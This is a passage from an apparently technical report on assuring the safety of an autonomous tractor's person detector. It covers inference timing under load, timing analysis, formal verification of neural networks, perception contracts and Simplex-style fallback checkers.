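| CPU 75% | 10.6 | 73.7 | 122.1 |
| CPU 100% | 10.6 | 70.9 | 117.0 |
| Combined | 10.6 | 104.0 | 165.1 |

The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of runs finish. On the GPU, it was 10.9 ms under every load shown. On the CPU, a load of only 25% pushed the 99th percentile past the deadline, although the average of 33 ms was well below it. No class probability changed by more than 0.05 throughout, so both versions would have passed an accuracy test.

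Swami attributes the GPU's steady timing to separate data channels and reserved memory bandwidth. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two versions also differ in software, number format and what the timer covered. Swami reports memory load as how full the memory was, which is a poor measure of how much data was moving. Swami also states that the GPU times include preprocessing, but lists preprocessing latency among the things not evaluated. The paper is a single-author preprint on one small network, so it is weak evidence that a tractor's GPU is safe from interference.

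The CPU results are more useful because the tractor's preprocessing and planning may run on the CPU. If the combined load slowed preprocessing as much as it slowed the CPU version of the network, a step that normally takes 10 ms would take 72 ms, exceeding the 15 ms limit.

### Sharing the GPU

A manufacturer may want to run the weed-mapping network on the same GPU as the person detector. Swami reports that up to four additional GPU programs had no effect but gives no timings for those tests. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) reports clear interference on an Orin Nano.

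The team first looked for the highest rate at which each of six networks could run alone without a timeout, meaning a run that doesn't finish in its allotted time. At each rate, three further batches of 1,000 runs also had to finish without a timeout. The team then ran one copy of a network at its highest rate while gradually speeding up a second copy, and counted the first copy's timeouts. Swami's network needed the GPU for only about a tenth of the time, which may explain part of the disagreement.

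Martín and colleagues also tried Green Contexts, an NVIDIA feature that reserves a number of SMs for each program. With four of the Orin Nano's eight SMs, the classifier ResNet-18 processed 70 images a second instead of 127, and reserving the SMs still did not protect it from interference by a second program running at the same time. Two programs together drew close to 20 W, the module's maximum, and the GPU's clock speed repeatedly fell to about half.

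The team then repeated the experiment on an AGX Orin, with the same number of SMs per program and the same GPU clock speed. This module had spare power, and timeouts dropped sharply. The clock readings support the team's conclusion that power was the problem. But the AGX Orin also has more memory bandwidth, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the additional power.

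Green Contexts leave the memory shared. *PairSight* (2026) found that when programs have separate SMs, most of the remaining interference comes from the shared cache and memory, and that operations that move a lot of data are affected most. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides the memory too. On an A100 data-centre card, it kept timeouts near zero for a medium-sized network but not for a large one at high rates. The Jetson modules in the study don't support it.

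Babaei (2025), in *DARIS*, argues against strict division. On a desktop RTX 2080 Ti, giving each program its own SMs sharply reduced throughput. Deadline misses generally fell when the programs' shares added up to more SMs than the card had. No high-priority task missed a deadline in the main experiments, and fewer than 7% of low-priority tasks did in the configuration with the highest throughput.

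The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Babaei's scheduler runs high-priority tasks first and rejects low-priority work when the GPU is busy, while the programs in Martín and colleagues simply competed for the GPU. Babaei's scheduler also aims for high throughput with few missed deadlines, and explicitly doesn't guarantee that every high-priority task will finish on time.

For the example tractor, the safest choice is to reserve the GPU for the person detector. If the weed-mapping network has to share it, the software should start that network only after the detector has finished a frame, and only if the network can finish before the next frame arrives. In either case, memory traffic from the CPU can still delay the detector.

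### Taking the CPU out of the loop

In most systems the CPU starts every round of GPU work, so a delay in the operating system also delays the network. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) remove this dependence in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*. The CPU launches a loop once, and from then on the GPU checks for new pictures, processes them and writes out the results.

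The NVIDIA team ran five image classifiers for 50,000 rounds each on a workstation while other programs loaded the CPU. The conventional version had a CPU core to itself, but its slowest and fastest rounds still differed by 1 to 2 ms for four of the networks. For the fifth, they differed by 98 ms because of a rare stall, although the median was only 0.8 ms. With the loop on the GPU, the difference stayed below 0.1 ms for all five.

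The team also timed a complete chain from camera to display at 60 frames a second. Jitter fell from 4.83 to 0.66 ms, and the slowest response time fell from 18.8 to 13.4 ms. The tractor travels less than 2 cm in the 5 ms saved, but almost 30 cm during a 98 ms stall.

The method requires fixed clock speeds and does not control competition for cache and memory. The camera test relied on a separate workstation graphics card and a special network card. Sinha and colleagues leave controlling motors through a vehicle bus to future work, so the tractor's stop command would still have to pass through the CPU.

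### Calculating a worst case

Static analysis can bound the worst-case execution time (WCET) using the program and a model of the processor, without running the program. The analyst determines the most times each loop can repeat and the longest each instruction can take, then adds up the times along the slowest path. If a layer performs one million multiplications that take at most five cycles each, the bound is five million cycles, or 5 ms at one billion cycles a second. The bound is proven provided that the processor model is correct and includes every source of interference.

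The fixed loops of most detection networks suit this method well, but commercial GPUs do not. Their makers don't publish enough about the scheduler, caches and memory to model them reliably. Assuming the worst for everything unknown makes the bound too long to be useful. Even for a well-understood processor, the ACETONE analysis in the previous section gave a bound of 27 s for an image classifier.

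Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, deal with one of the unknowns, the order in which the GPU starts its kernels. Their software sorts the kernels into groups that fit on the GPU at the same time and gives each kernel SMs in proportion to its work. Each group waits until the one before it has finished, so the order within a group no longer matters. If C is the running time of a kernel, the total response time R satisfies

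R ≤ sum over all groups of (the largest C in the group).

For example, if the first group contains one 4 ms kernel, the second contains two kernels of 6 and 5 ms, and the last contains one 3 ms kernel, the bound is the sum of the longest kernel times in each group, or 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 ms.

On an Orin Nano, this reduced the slowest of 100 runs of a numerical benchmark from 86 to 74 ms. Even with the enforced order, the slowest run took 45% longer than the average of 51 ms. The bound applies to a single task with the GPU to itself and depends on kernel times that must be established separately. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their measured times with the bound, and the benchmarks were not neural networks.

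### Measuring and extrapolating

The usual alternative is to time many runs on the real computer and add a margin to the slowest time. If the slowest run takes 47 ms, a margin of 25% gives 59 ms, just inside the tractor's limit. No theory establishes that 25% is enough, and a margin cannot make up for testing under too little load. Without load, 99% of the CPU runs in Swami finished within 18.6 ms. Even five times that, 93 ms, is less than the average under combined load.

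Babaei's scheduler continually sets its estimate to the longest time in a recent window. The estimate follows changes in load, but it rises only after a slow run.

Probabilistic analysis gives a time limit together with the probability that a run exceeds it. One method, extreme-value statistics, estimates this probability from the slowest runs. The analyst chooses a threshold u and fits a curve to the times above it. For many kinds of data, this part of the distribution has approximately the form

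P(T > u + y) = q(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where T is the running time and y is the distance above the threshold. The share of runs above the threshold is q, σ sets the scale of the excess, and ξ describes how slowly the curve falls. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes qe^(−y/σ).

Suppose 50 of 5,000 runs take longer than 50 ms, by an average of 1 ms, and none reaches 60 ms. With ξ = 0 and σ = 1 ms, the probability of exceeding 60 ms is 0.01 × e^(−10), or about one in 2.2 million. At 36,000 frames an hour, that is about one overrun every 61 hours. A curve with the same average excess but a heavier tail (ξ = 0.25, σ = 0.75 ms) gives a probability of about one in 35,000, or about one overrun an hour. Fifty values are too few to show reliably which curve is right.

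The choice of threshold also affects the estimate, and *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (Toba, Yano and Azumi, 2025) points out that there is no definitive rule for choosing it. According to earlier work cited in *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024), choosing one type of extreme-value curve in advance can produce unsafe estimates. The basic method also requires independent runs under the same conditions as in operation. If the computer never overheated during the test, its slowest runs contain no information about overheating.

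Toba and colleagues avoid the threshold by using Markov's inequality instead of a fitted curve. For any running time T, P(T ≥ b) is at most the average of T divided by b. With an average of 45 ms and a limit of 60 ms, this gives a valid bound of 75%, which is too loose to be useful. Replacing T and b with their kth powers can give a much lower bound.

An earlier method of this kind could still be very cautious on timing data from the Autoware driving software. For one function, its bound on the time exceeded in one run in 1,000 was about twice the longest time observed. Toba and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by replacing powers with functions that level off, so that rare, very long runs count for less. The inequality is a theorem, but the average in it has to be measured, so an unrepresentative test can make this bound unsafe too.

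### What 5,000 runs without an overrun show

If inference on the example tractor stays within 60 ms in 5,000 consecutive runs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the overrun rate of 3/5,000, or 0.0006 per frame. At 10 Hz, this bound is about 22 overruns an hour. Lowering it to one an hour requires 108,000 frames without an overrun, which takes three hours of testing. Lowering it to one per 1,000 hours requires 3,000 hours of testing without an overrun.

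The 5,000 runs last 8 minutes and 20 seconds. The Raspberry Pi in *Seeing at the Edge* took at least 14 minutes to start throttling, so a test of this length would have missed it.

Frame times are also not independent, because a hot chip or busy memory usually slows many frames in a row. In Kang's measurements, the probability of missing a deadline right after a previous miss was as high as 0.74, compared with 0.001 if misses were independent. Up to 16 misses occurred in a row.

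At 22 overruns an hour, two in a row would occur about once in 77 hours if overruns were independent. If each overrun instead had a 0.74 probability of being followed by another in the next frame, the same 22 overruns would form between five and six bursts an hour, about three of which would last at least three frames.

The length of a burst of overruns matters because the tracker needs two consecutive detections. If the computer starts to overrun after the tracker has detected a person once, and the software discards late results, the tracker has to start again. A burst of n lost frames can therefore delay the stop by n + 1 frame intervals. With one lost frame, the tractor travels up to 60 cm farther, which is within the 1 m safety margin in its required detection distance. With three it travels up to 1.2 m farther, which exceeds the margin, and with 16 up to 5.1 m. Overruns may also be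 most frequent when people are present, because a picking crew gives the software more detection boxes to process.

The requirement should therefore limit the pattern of overruns as well as their rate, for example by allowing at most one overrun in any ten consecutive frames. The team should also count complete sessions instead of frames, as Kang did with separate runs. If 300 sessions, each starting with a cold computer, pass without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation is 1% per session.

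### Testing the finished computer

The test must run on the production computer in its own housing, with the final software and power mode. A new build of the engine requires a new test because it may run at a different speed. The team fixes the clock speeds and reads them back, since a setting can fail to take effect without an error message. The boards in Kang's study silently rounded unsupported memory speeds up, and *Ripple* lists a CPU clock limit that the system accepted but did not apply.

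The load should include everything the tractor can run at once, such as all its cameras, data recording, the video link to the farmer's phone and a map update. A program that continuously reads and writes memory can stand in for software that the manufacturer may add later. The recordings should include the busiest scenes, with enough detections to reach the cap on boxes. The team then heats the housing to the highest temperature the operating limits allow, waits until the chip's temperature stops rising and keeps the test running for several hours.

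Software timestamps miss any delay before the first stamp or after the last. To time the complete chain, Sinha and colleagues switched on a light in front of the camera, detected its image on the display with a sensor, and timed both events with one clock. On the tractor, a panel with a life-size photograph of a person could spring up in front of the camera and close a switch as it rises. A pressure sensor in the brake line would record the end of the chain. The time between the two signals has to stay within 500 ms, and timestamps from each step show where any excess arose.

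During operation, a watchdog timer triggers a stop unless it receives a valid message before the deadline. It should run on a small separate controller near the brakes so it keeps working if the main computer freezes. Each message should carry the number and capture time of the newest image that has passed through the whole chain, because a simple "still running" signal from another program would continue even if the network had stopped.

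If messages normally arrive every 100 ms, a timeout of 200 ms tolerates one missing message. Suppose the computer freezes just after sending a message. The exposure used for that message began 170 ms earlier, and a person visible in it but not yet confirmed may have appeared another 100 ms before that. Adding 200 ms for the watchdog and 130 ms for the brakes brings the total to 600 ms. Tolerating one missing message therefore uses 30 cm of the safety margin. The machine's behavior after the watchdog triggers is part of the fallback design.

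The test report should state whether each time limit is proven or supported only by measurement. For inference, it might read: "In 40 sessions at 45 °C and full load, the slowest run took 54 ms, a measured margin of 6 ms below the 60 ms limit." For the watchdog, the team may be able to use static analysis to prove that the stop command follows within the set time, because the controller can be a simple, well-documented chip with a few hundred lines of code.

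## What mathematical proof can show about a neural network

A time limit from static analysis holds for every run of the code, including runs that nobody has tried. A proof about a network's output is just as general. It has the form

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) has property P.

For example, X could be every picture that differs from one photograph of a kneeling worker by at most one brightness level per pixel, and P could be "the score for 'person' is at least 0.5". Testers can try a million of these pictures and still miss one that fails, while a proof covers them all. But the proof covers only the pictures in X and only the property P.

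### A network small enough to check by hand

Most networks in this research combine additions and multiplications with a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with two inputs, x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

y = h1 − h2

The task is to prove that y always stays below 0.2.

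The simplest method, interval propagation, tracks only the smallest and largest possible values at each step. Here x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 0.4, and x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Neither can be negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged, and y lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. These bounds are correct, but the upper bound of 0.3 is too high to prove the claim.

The upper bound is loose because h1 reaches 0.4 only when x1 is 0.6, while h2 falls to 0.1 only when x1 is 0.4. Keeping the formulas instead of the intervals avoids this contradiction:

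y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 0.5) = 0.5 − 2·x2.

The first input cancels out, so y lies between −0.3 and 0.1, which proves the claim.

Cutting the input ranges into smaller pieces also works. If x1 varies only over a slice of width w, the interval method gives an upper bound of 0.1 + w. Three equal slices bring this down to 0.17, again below 0.2. Slicing takes little computation with two inputs and is still feasible with five, where ten slices per input make 100,000 boxes. It is infeasible for a camera image with hundreds of thousands of inputs.

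ReLU causes more trouble when its input can have either sign. Suppose x2 can go up to 0.5, so that x1 − x2 runs from −0.1 to 0.4. No single straight-line formula now describes h1. Linear bound propagation therefore encloses ReLU between straight lines. For an input z between a negative l and a positive u, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is 0.8z + 0.08 here. It leads to y ≤ 0.58 − 0.2·x1 − 1.8·x2, which is at most 0.14. The true maximum is still 0.1, so this bound proves that y stays below 0.2 but not that it stays below 0.12.

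Branch and bound gets a tighter bound by treating the two cases separately. If x1 is at least x2, then y = 0.5 − 2·x2, which is at most 0.1. If x1 is smaller than x2, then h1 is zero, both inputs are at least 0.4, and y is below −0.3. In both cases, y stays below 0.12. But thirty undecided ReLUs can produce over a billion combinations of cases, so the method is practical only when good bounds eliminate most of them early.

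### Exact answers and quick ones

A constraint solver can also handle both cases. It gives each undecided ReLU a switch a, which is either 0 or 1, and replaces h = ReLU(z) with four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, they force h to equal z, and when a = 0, they force h to be zero. The solver then looks for an input that breaks the claim, such as one with y ≥ 0.12. If it finds one, the engineers can inspect the counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, the claim is proven.

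A method is sound if it never reports a proof of a false claim, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time and memory. Incomplete methods are typically sound, according to *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, but they may return "unknown", as linear bounds did for 0.12. Complete methods can take far too long. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cite a result that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. In practice, tools try quick bounds first and split cases only where those fail.

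### What the best tools can prove

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, a competition with common file formats, hardware of equal cost and fixed time limits. The 2025 main track had 16 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2026 main track, which had 24 sets with 3,373 properties to prove or refute.

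The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 properties, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. The table shows its results on seven of the sets.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Average time limit (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 116 |
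| Classifying sentences for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 20 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 209 |
| Small object detector (YOLO) | – | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 300 |
| Traffic signs, mostly one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 480 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 100 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 1,200 |

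Almost a third of the properties concern the tiny sentence classifiers, which raise the tool's overall share of settled properties to 94%. Without them, it settled 91%. The 94% also isn't the share of pictures on which a network is robust, because the designers of several sets removed the easy cases.

Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the network's size. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties let only a single pixel change. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers multiply and divide values that depend on the input, and straight lines give only loose bounds on those operations. This matters because many newer perception models are transformers.

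Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. No other tool's results contradicted this, but the designers had already removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so the set is a poor check for false proofs. A manufacturer should run at least two tools. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

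### A field camera is much larger

The small YOLO detector is the closest of the seven to the example tractor's person detector. Its developers simplified an older detector for the competition. It takes a colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels. Even at half size, the tractor's picture is 640 by 360 pixels, which gives 691,200 input values, 85 times as many. If the tractor's view were shrunk to 52 rows, a crouching worker would be 5 pixels tall at 10 m and 2 pixels tall at 24 m.

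One set in the competition's second track contains six properties of a network with about 1.2 million inputs and 1.8 million parameters. The tools found counterexamples to all six. This shows that tools can already search for failures at the size of a field camera's picture, but it gives no example of a proof at that size.

### Dust, posture and crops

Most image proofs in the competition cover small changes to individual pixels. The transformer properties, for example, let each pixel value change by 1/255 of its range, about one brightness level. Proofs for larger changes are difficult even when networks are trained to make them easier. In one set, a network trained for changes of two levels classified 84% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66% as correct under every allowed change. When the same design was trained for changes of eight levels, those figures fell to 57%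 and 35%.

Dust and fog change pixels far more than that. In the earlier haze example, an object 24 m away kept 24% of its contrast. If we assume a dark jacket has a brightness of 50 on a scale to 255 and the haze has a brightness of 200, the jacket appears at 0.24 × 50 + 0.76 × 200 = 164, a change of 114 levels. A set X that let every pixel change by that much would also contain pictures in which nobody could see a person, so the property would be false and even a better tool could not prove it.

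A moving camera causes similar problems. The indoor set covers camera shifts of about 0.01 mm in either direction, but the tractor moves 30 cm between frames. Covering that distance would take about 15,000 such proofs laid end to end, and they would apply only to one scene and one straight line of travel.

To describe realistic changes, some researchers attach a second network that generates the pictures. In one set of competition problems, the inputs are a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A generator turns them into a small picture of a vehicle at that distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. Having only five inputs makes proof feasible, and α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. A similar generator could produce pictures of people in maize, but the proof would cover only the people it can generate. If its training pictures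 included nobody kneeling over a pipe, the proof would probably not cover a person in that position.

The property can also leave out something important. The YOLO property, for example, requires only that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence, so it doesn't limit false alarms. It also doesn't cover the tracker or the distance at which the tractor must detect a person.

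### Proofs and the computer's arithmetic

The hand proof used real numbers, but computers round, so a bound that holds for the formula can fail in the program. In the small network, y is never more than 0.1 in exact arithmetic, but ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gives 0.10000000000000003 at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2.

Such errors are harmless when a claim has some margin, as "below 0.2" does, but they can invalidate a proof near a decision threshold. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases and found inputs for which a complete verifier's robustness claims were false.

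Rounding also affected the competition's rules. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another had a counterexample to it accepted. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers ran each one through a fixed version of a reference program, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results still depend on which version is used. Some tools can include rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on a CPU.

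Eight-bit engines round much more coarsely. Suppose every value in the small network, including the constant 0.5, is rounded to a whole multiple of 0.047, the step size from the earlier quantisation example. The input 0.2 becomes four steps and the constant becomes eleven, so the largest output is 11 − 2 × 4 = 3 steps, or 0.14. The proof that y stays below 0.12 no longer applies, although y still stays below 0.2. A tool could instead treat rounding as an unknown error of up to half a step wherever it occurs. The resulting bound is safe, but here it is 0.22, which is too high to prove even that y stays below 0.2.

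Exact verification of the integer version is harder in theory. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) showed in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that it is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. Most researchers believe the hardest of these problems are harder than any in NP. The result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out proofs for a particular small network. The traffic-sign results don't settle whether such proofs are feasible either, because 36 of the 45 properties were false. The winner proved none, but at most nine could have been proved.

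### Learned controllers

A network that sets speed or steering from a few measurements is much better suited to proof than one that processes images. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and three tools proved or disproved all 186 of their properties. But a correct output at one moment doesn't guarantee that a vehicle stays safe. Each command changes the next measurement, so the proof has to cover the network and the vehicle together.

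Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible positions and speeds. It bounds the commands the network could give for that set, then uses equations of motion to enclose every state the vehicle could reach before the next command. It repeats both steps for each later command. If no enclosure touches the unsafe region, every run from the starting set is safe for the time covered.

Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on 12 such problems. In one, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 s, and that car has to keep a safe distance for 5 s. The tool CORA took 3.2 s to prove that it does, for a range of starting gaps and speeds.

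Small errors in the enclosures can build up. For a spacecraft docking controller, CORA's reachable set grew so fast that it couldn't prove anything, although simulated runs appeared stable. CORA proved that a cart could balance a pole only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can help. For a robot avoiding an obstacle, CORA needed 2.3 s with a controller trained this way, compared with 412 s for an ordinary one.

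A proof depends on the equations of motion as much as on the network. None of the 12 models includes tyre grip, soil or slope. For the example tractor on a 10° slope, halving the coefficient of friction from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the stopping distance from 3.6 m to 21 m. A proof that assumed 0.4 would be mathematically sound, but its result would be wrong in a wet hollow where the coefficient was 0.2. A proof covering every value from 0.2 to 0.4 would apply to more ground, but the tractor would have to allow 21 m for every stop.

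A model can also be too favourable if it ignores delays. One of the four tools, immrax, treats the controller as if it reacted continuously instead of at intervals, so its proofs leave out the delay between commands. The tractor's latency budget allows up to 370 ms between an obstacle's appearance and the start of braking, and the equations have to include that delay.

These proofs also assume that the controller receives the true distance and speed. If the distance comes from a camera, the proof needs a bound on the camera's error.

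### Perception contracts

A perception contract supplies such a bound. For each true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, it lists the readings that perception may give. Every actual reading under the stated conditions must be on the list, a requirement called conformance. The controller must also keep the vehicle within a set of safe states for every reading on the list.

Suppose a contract for the example tractor states that the reported distance to a person is within 20% (an assumed value) of the true distance. The tractor must react before the person is within 10 m. At 10 m the reading could be as high as 12 m, so the software has to stop the tractor at any reading of 12 m or less. This means the tractor may stop early for a person 15 m away, because that distance could also give a reading of 12 m. This proof doesn't require anyone to analyse the network's millions of parameters,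 but someone still has to show that the error stays within 20%.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used the idea to correct a simulated car's perception as it drove. The true state is unknown, so their software works backwards from a reading to the states that could have produced it. It then picks the riskiest of these, such as the one with the shortest gap to the car ahead, and passes it to the controller. The car provably stays safe if the true state is always among these possible states and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

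The car had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane. One network detected the vehicle and another detected the lane. The team combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the networks, it completed only the nine in clear weather, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. Correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45 (73%).

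The uncorrected car had failed in all 33 of those runs. With the correction, they took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. This small delay suggests that the car didn't stay safe merely by driving very slowly or stopping.

In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was not always among the candidates. The team had trained another network to produce the candidates, using 5,000 pairs of true states and readings from three hours of simulated driving, rather than deriving them from a proven contract. On test data, the candidates included the true state 91.2% of the time. The proof requires them to include it every time, and at the tractor's ten pictures a second, the remaining 8.8% would amount to nearly one failure a second.

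The choice of controller also seems to have mattered. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, and another had none in its 15 bad-weather scenarios. The scenarios cover only three roads and one pair of perception networks, so the 73% is not an estimate of how often correction would work on other roads or with other networks.

The hardest problem off the road is a person whom the network doesn't detect at all. The simulation always had a vehicle ahead, and the network had to estimate its distance. A tractor usually has nobody in front of it. When the network reports nobody, the possible states still include an undetected person 10 m ahead, so always assuming the riskiest state would stop the tractor permanently. To avoid this, the contract has to rule out missed people within a certain distance, and showing that the network meets this contract requires the same field encounters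 as measuring its miss rate.

A team would also need true positions for comparison. A simulator provides these, but in a field both the tractor and the person would have to carry accurate satellite receivers. The recordings would have to cover dust, low sun and each stage of crop growth. The team would have to count contract violations by encounter, as it does misses, so the proof would depend on a statistical estimate.

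### Whether partial proofs are worth having

Critics can point out that partial proofs cover the parts least likely to hurt anyone. Proving that a detector tolerates one brightness level of noise doesn't make it more likely to find a person in dust, but a buyer may think "formally verified" means that it is. The proofs also require specialists, who might prevent more injuries by collecting examples of encounters with people who kneel or lie down. Training a detector to make proofs easier may also cause it to miss more people.

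Mathematical verification is useful partly because failed proofs can reveal faults. Each of the 1,182 counterexamples in the competition is a specific input that breaks a stated requirement, and random tests could easily have missed some of them. Verification can also be inexpensive. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that needs no licence, settled 1,551 of the 3,373 properties. Engineers can rerun the proofs automatically after each retraining, whereas they have to collect field encounters all over again.

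Each argument holds for different components. For the tractor's person detector, searching for counterexamples is useful, but proving robustness to pixel noise adds little, and the money is better spent on field recordings. For a learned speed controller with five inputs, a proof can cover combinations of speed, slope and distance that no test programme would reach. A proof can likewise cover untested cases in the ordinary code that turns a confirmed detection into a stop command.

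Such a proof is useful only if its assumptions are stated and checked. If the speed controller is proved safe for friction of at least 0.3 and a distance error of at most 20%, both figures belong in the operating limits. The brake test from the operating limits can partly check the friction. The distance error needs a runtime monitor, and the tractor needs a safe response for when that monitor raises an alarm.

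## Designing and testing the fallback

The fallback is what the machine does when it cannot rely on the network, a sensor or the computer. The example tractor might slow to 1 m/s because its lens is dirty, or stop because a lidar detected something the network missed. The designers must decide which component may take control from the network, which signals trigger the change, and what state the machine should end up in.

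### A simple component that can overrule a complex one

Most designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally drives the vehicle, a high-assurance controller that keeps it safe, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers also call this arrangement "doer and checker". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to be as capable as the advanced one. On a tractor, it doesn't need to follow a crop row and often only needs to brake, so it can be small enough to verify.

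The decision module has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. For the example tractor, the required detection distance is 10 m from the camera, or 7.6 m from the front of the machine. The module has to trigger a stop once anything in the path is that close, regardless of the network's output. The half-second reaction time has to include the module's wait for the next lidar scan.

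*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built on a small rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. The software divides one computer into two isolated parts. One part runs the neural network that steers the rover. The other runs the decision module and the safe controller, and only this part can command the motors. It uses lidar distances, updated ten times a second, to check three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outermost zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the innermost zone stops the rover, and an operator has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

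When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safe controller commanded a stop within 100 ms. The team also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, but the zones limited the rover's speed and it finished its course. The checking can take very little computing time. On the team's other test system, a balancing pendulum, assessing the state took less than 0.4 µs and the switching logic took at most 3.2 µs.

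The rover tests took place in laboratory corridors, without slopes, dust or plants. Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 m wide. Large side zones would cause the same problem for a tractor between crop rows.

### How far a guarantee reaches

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a lidar detector for cars whose range they can prove. At distance x, it is certain to find any obstacle at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.04 and b is 0.1 m. The guarantee then covers a person lying down, 25 cm high, only within

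(0.25 − 0.1)/0.04 = 3.75 m.

With this lidar on its front, a half-second reaction time and a 1 m margin, the example tractor could stop for that person on the 10° slope from about 2.5 m/s. The proof therefore sets a speed limit below the tractor's 3 m/s.

Stubble 15 cm high leaves 10 cm of the body exposed, and if only that part counts, the guaranteed range falls to zero. In standing maize, the tractor would never move, because the detector would correctly find obstacles everywhere but could not distinguish a person from a plant.

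In an earlier version of the system, the safety software could overrule the network only by stopping the car. Now it first sends the violated limit back to the driving software, which makes a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it is within the limit and stops otherwise. On the tractor, replanning would take up to 25 ms, during which the tractor would travel up to 7.5 cm, and could often let it pass slowly instead of stopping. The safety proof assumes that a safe action always exists. It would not apply on a 12° slope with a friction coefficient of 0.2, where braking cannot stop the tractor.

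### Checkers for the field

The definition of an obstacle protective system in part 1 of ISO's farm machinery series covers systems that react to sensors, perception software or bumpers. The main options differ in what they miss:

| Checker | What it responds to | Weakness in crops | Weakness in dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated lidar | Anything that reflects its light | Plants hide people and look like obstacles | Dust reflects the light and hides what is behind it |
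| Radar | Metal strongly, people weakly | Wet leaves can drown out a person's echo | Slight |
| Bumper | Contact | Stiff stalks can trigger it | Caked dirt can jam it |
| Geofence | The tractor's position | Ignores people inside the boundary | Ignores people inside the boundary |
| Speed and tilt limits | The tractor's own motion | Cannot warn of a hidden ditch | Cannot warn of a hidden ditch |
| Remote supervisor | Video | Cannot see people the crop hides from the camera | Sees a brown picture |

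A safety rating mainly means that the manufacturer has shown how reliably the device detects its own hardware faults, so a safety-rated device may still be unable to find a person in maize.

A bumper is the only one of these that responds reliably to a person completely hidden by the crop, but it works only at low speed. If full braking starts 150 ms after contact, a tractor moving at 3 m/s on flat ground travels 45 cm before it brakes and 1.15 m while braking, so the bumper would have to compress by 1.6 m. A bumper with 30 cm of soft travel protects a person only up to about 1 m/s. ISO's definition allows for machines whose contact does no harm, which could include a slow, light field robot.

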